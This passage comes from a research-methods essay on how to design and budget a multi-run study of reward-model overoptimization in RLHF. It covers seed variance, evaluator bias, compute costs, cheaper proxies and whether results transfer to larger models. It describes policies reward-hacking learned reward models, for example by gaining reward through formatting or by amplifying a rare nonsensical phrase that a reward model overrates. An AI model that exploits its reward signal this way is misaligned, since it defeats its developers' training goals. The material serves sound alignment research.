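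Some behaviors vary more between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies three times on each of two reward objectives and measured how much their behavior depended on their reasoning. Under one objective the measure was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed. An error bar calculated from the test questions alone would not include this variation. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted.

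There is less evidence on σ_u. In the classic experiment, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On the two tasks with human preference data, the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

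These reward models also disagreed about quality, which matters more than choosing different but equally good responses. The responses that each model scored highest got clearly lower scores from reward models with a different pretraining seed. Reward models that shared its pretraining scored them somewhat higher than those did. The disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of the reward models, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A small spread in accuracy is therefore no reason to use only one reward-model seed.

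Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) repeated the fine-tuning part with a newer model in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Their ten reward models, all built from Gemma 2B with the same data and settings, gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. But raw scores can exaggerate such disagreement because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the usual training loss, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain. It would be more informative to measure how much the score difference between two responses to the same prompt varies across the models.

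Neither study gives σ_u for trained policies. The closest evidence may be the two RewardBench 2 policies that ended 0.8 points apart after training on reward models with the same recipe, but that gap also includes run-to-run noise. The value of 1 point is therefore an assumption, which a team should check with a pilot before fixing the number of reward models.

Varying the reward model's seed also can't show how the results would differ with another pretraining run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributed 49 percent of the variance in refusal rates among 150 small language models to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed. The design above compares one Qwen model with one Llama model, so its results would apply only to those two models, not to others their developers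 might have trained on the same text.

### Rules to settle before the first run

Unequal tuning confounded several of the ablations. To prevent this, the team could try the same three learning rates on each combination of optimizer and starting policy, using a spare reward model that is excluded from the rest of the study. It would keep the best rate for each combination, so no reward model in the study would have settings chosen to suit it. A team that plans to retune after switching reward models should instead tune for each reward model, with the same number of trials.

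To make β comparable across reward models, the team should score the same set of responses from both starting policies with every reward model, then divide each model's scores by their average spread within a prompt. This also makes β roughly comparable between RLOO and GRPO at the start of training, provided the code applies the KL penalty after GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Rescaling removes any effect of a reward model's original scale, so measuring that effect would take a few extra runs with unscaled rewards.

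Reward scale is easy to get wrong. In the study of edited reward models, Wang and colleagues ran a test that raised and lowered a reward by equal amounts, and at first they used the same scaling constants for both versions. This left the lowered version with 1.35 times the reward spread of the raised one, so they cancelled the runs before looking at any results and started again with equal spreads.

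The evaluator should come from a different model family from the policies and the reward models. The gold reward in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* came from one model built on Qwen and one built on Llama, the same families as the policies. The Qwen-based one favored Qwen responses by about 0.05 standard deviations more than the other did. To address this, Wang and colleagues averaged the two and also reported results under each one separately. They added two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family, which agreed with the gold reward on 85 and 86 percent of test pairs. The judges were shown each pair in both orders, and in about one pair in six they chose the same position both times.

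The team should report each run's whole gold reward curve, not only the best checkpoint as Malik and colleagues did, and make the main comparison at a fixed step. Picking the peak from a noisy curve can make gold reward seem to decline when it didn't. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with no true loss of gold reward, the apparent drop from peak to end averaged 0.09 standard deviations, and smoothing the curve before picking the peak reduced this to 0.02. Intermediate checkpoints are also worth saving. Wang and colleagues kept only the last checkpoint from each run, so they couldn't find out when the policies learned to invent details.

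A study of edited reward models also needs a placebo comparison to show how much results vary without a deliberate edit. The 96-run design provides one by training policies on reward models made with the same recipe but different seeds.

Finally, the team should write down its main outcome and its predictions before training. With 15 effects and five outcomes there are 75 tests, and about four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if no factor had any effect. The team can forecast the early changes in each behavior by scoring samples from the starting policies, as in the study of edited reward models. Each forecast should be precise enough that the results could contradict it. Wang and colleagues set numerical criteria in advance for their follow-up experiments, but they admit that one was weak because it accepted any value within about a factor of three of their earlier estimate.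 They also logged four design changes made after writing the plan.

### What it would cost

The 54 factorial runs in the study of edited reward models used 770 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about 14 per 200-step run. At that rate, 96 runs would take about 1,400 GPU-hours and cost less than $3,000 if an A100 rents for $2 an hour. Preliminary, failed and discarded runs would add to that. They increased that project's total by about a sixth, from 2,950 GPU-hours to 3,450.

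But 200 steps would probably be too few. Those runs continued from policies that had already trained for 600 steps, while the policies in this design would start fresh. In one of the original Qwen runs, gold reward didn't peak until step 370. The capture index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600. A 200-step study would end before most of the overoptimization it is meant to explain. The 96 runs of 600 steps would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, at about 30 per run.

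The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters if the policies write the same amount of text. The costs for the larger models in this table are extrapolated on that basis from the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Model size | 96 runs of 200 steps | 96 runs of 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1,400 GPU-hours | 2,900 GPU-hours |
| 8 billion | 6,400 GPU-hours | 13,600 GPU-hours |
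| 70 billion | 56,000 GPU-hours | 119,000 GPU-hours |

Training a policy to reason at length can take far more compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used math problems with checkable answers, one ablation run of an 8-billion-parameter model took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so 96 such runs would take at least 336,000 GPU-hours. The entire 600-step study at 1.7 billion parameters would use fewer GPU-hours than one of those runs.

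### Cheaper substitutes

Best-of-n takes much less compute than training, so it is a good way to run the pilot for σ_u. Wang and colleagues used 67 GPU-hours to score all their best-of-n samples. The team can use several reward models from one recipe to choose from the same responses, then compare the gold rewards of the chosen responses. But this might underestimate σ_u, because reward models disagree more as training proceeds.

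Best-of-n is a poor substitute for the main experiment because it can't test the optimizer and can miss an effect of the reward model even at the same KL distance. At a distance of 4, replacing the Qwen reward model with the Llama one lowered the capture index by 0.28 on average under reinforcement learning, but raised it by only 0.005 under best-of-n. Best-of-n also missed a habit that took time to learn. Under the Qwen reward model, the Qwen policy gained rent from formatting only after step 100, and responses selected by best-of-n showed none. The lineage effect in RewardBench 2 also appeared only under PPO.

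Short runs can mislead in the same way, as with the edits whose ranking reversed between steps 30 and 200. Extrapolation may help when the reward is checkable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes fitting a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each run and using it to predict the next 8,000. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports reproducing later gains from early checkpoints in models with up to 14 billion parameters. But a checkable reward usually keeps measuring the same thing as training goes on, whereas with a learned reward model, the early curve may give no sign that gold reward is about to fall. Some design choices in the first paper also became unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a shorter run would have made them look safe.

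A third option is PoEM, Hamidieh and colleagues' method for predicting a policy by combining others. When the new reward was a weighted sum of reward models already used to train those policies, the predicted policies achieved 78 to 108 percent of the reward gain from actual training. However, all the policies must start from the same policy, and the theory assumes that they also share β. Hamidieh and colleagues didn't test whether the method works across different training prompts. In the 96-run design, the policy's base, the optimizer and β form eight settings, each with six reward models. In each setting, the team could train policies on four of the reward models and predict the policies for the other two, which would cut the number of runs by a third. But combining policies averages out their individual differences, so the predicted results might vary less than real ones and make σ_u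 look too small.

PoEM can also miss rare exploits. Suppose a starting policy writes a nonsensical phrase in one of every 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores those responses 1 point higher than all others. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would write the phrase in 69 percent of responses. But a sample of 3,200 responses from the starting policy would have a 73 percent chance of containing no example, and then nothing calculated from it could predict the problem. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that such an exploit can ruin a prediction without affecting the score that is supposed to show when predictions are reliable. Forecasts from covariances have the same weakness.

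### Would the results hold for larger models?

A developer of frontier models could object that results at 1.7 billion parameters don't carry over to much larger models. A larger policy starts out better, may find exploits that a small one never finds, and usually trains against a stronger reward model. The ablations partly support this objection. Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from the same reward model, and Ivison and colleagues found that the prompts had a very different effect on a newer starting policy.

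Some findings do carry over to somewhat larger models. Wang and colleagues examined three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that the share of responses with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training. Formatting was also the behavior their small Qwen reward model encouraged most. But the larger models were trained with DPO on other data, so the comparison shows that the behavior is common without establishing that it has the same cause. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 reward models also continued to disagree with each other as they grew, though only up to 3 billion parameters.

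*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The method trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with checkable rewards, measures how training changed its probabilities, and uses that change to train a 7-billion-parameter model. This worked better than direct reinforcement learning on the larger model and took less time. The larger model evidently benefited from what the smaller one had learned, at least on competition math. The experiment doesn't show that changing the reward model, optimizer or β would affect both models equally.

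A developer can use the small study to choose the few comparisons worth repeating at full scale. If it finds, for example, that extra preference data helps only with the smaller β, the developer could train three large reward models on each amount of data and run each at both values of β. That takes 12 runs instead of 96, and the 12 use about 1,700 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters. The developer should record the expected direction and size of the interaction beforehand. Six reward models would give only a weak test of the data's average effect, but the test of the interaction compares policies trained on the same reward model, so 12 runs could be enough to detect a large interaction.
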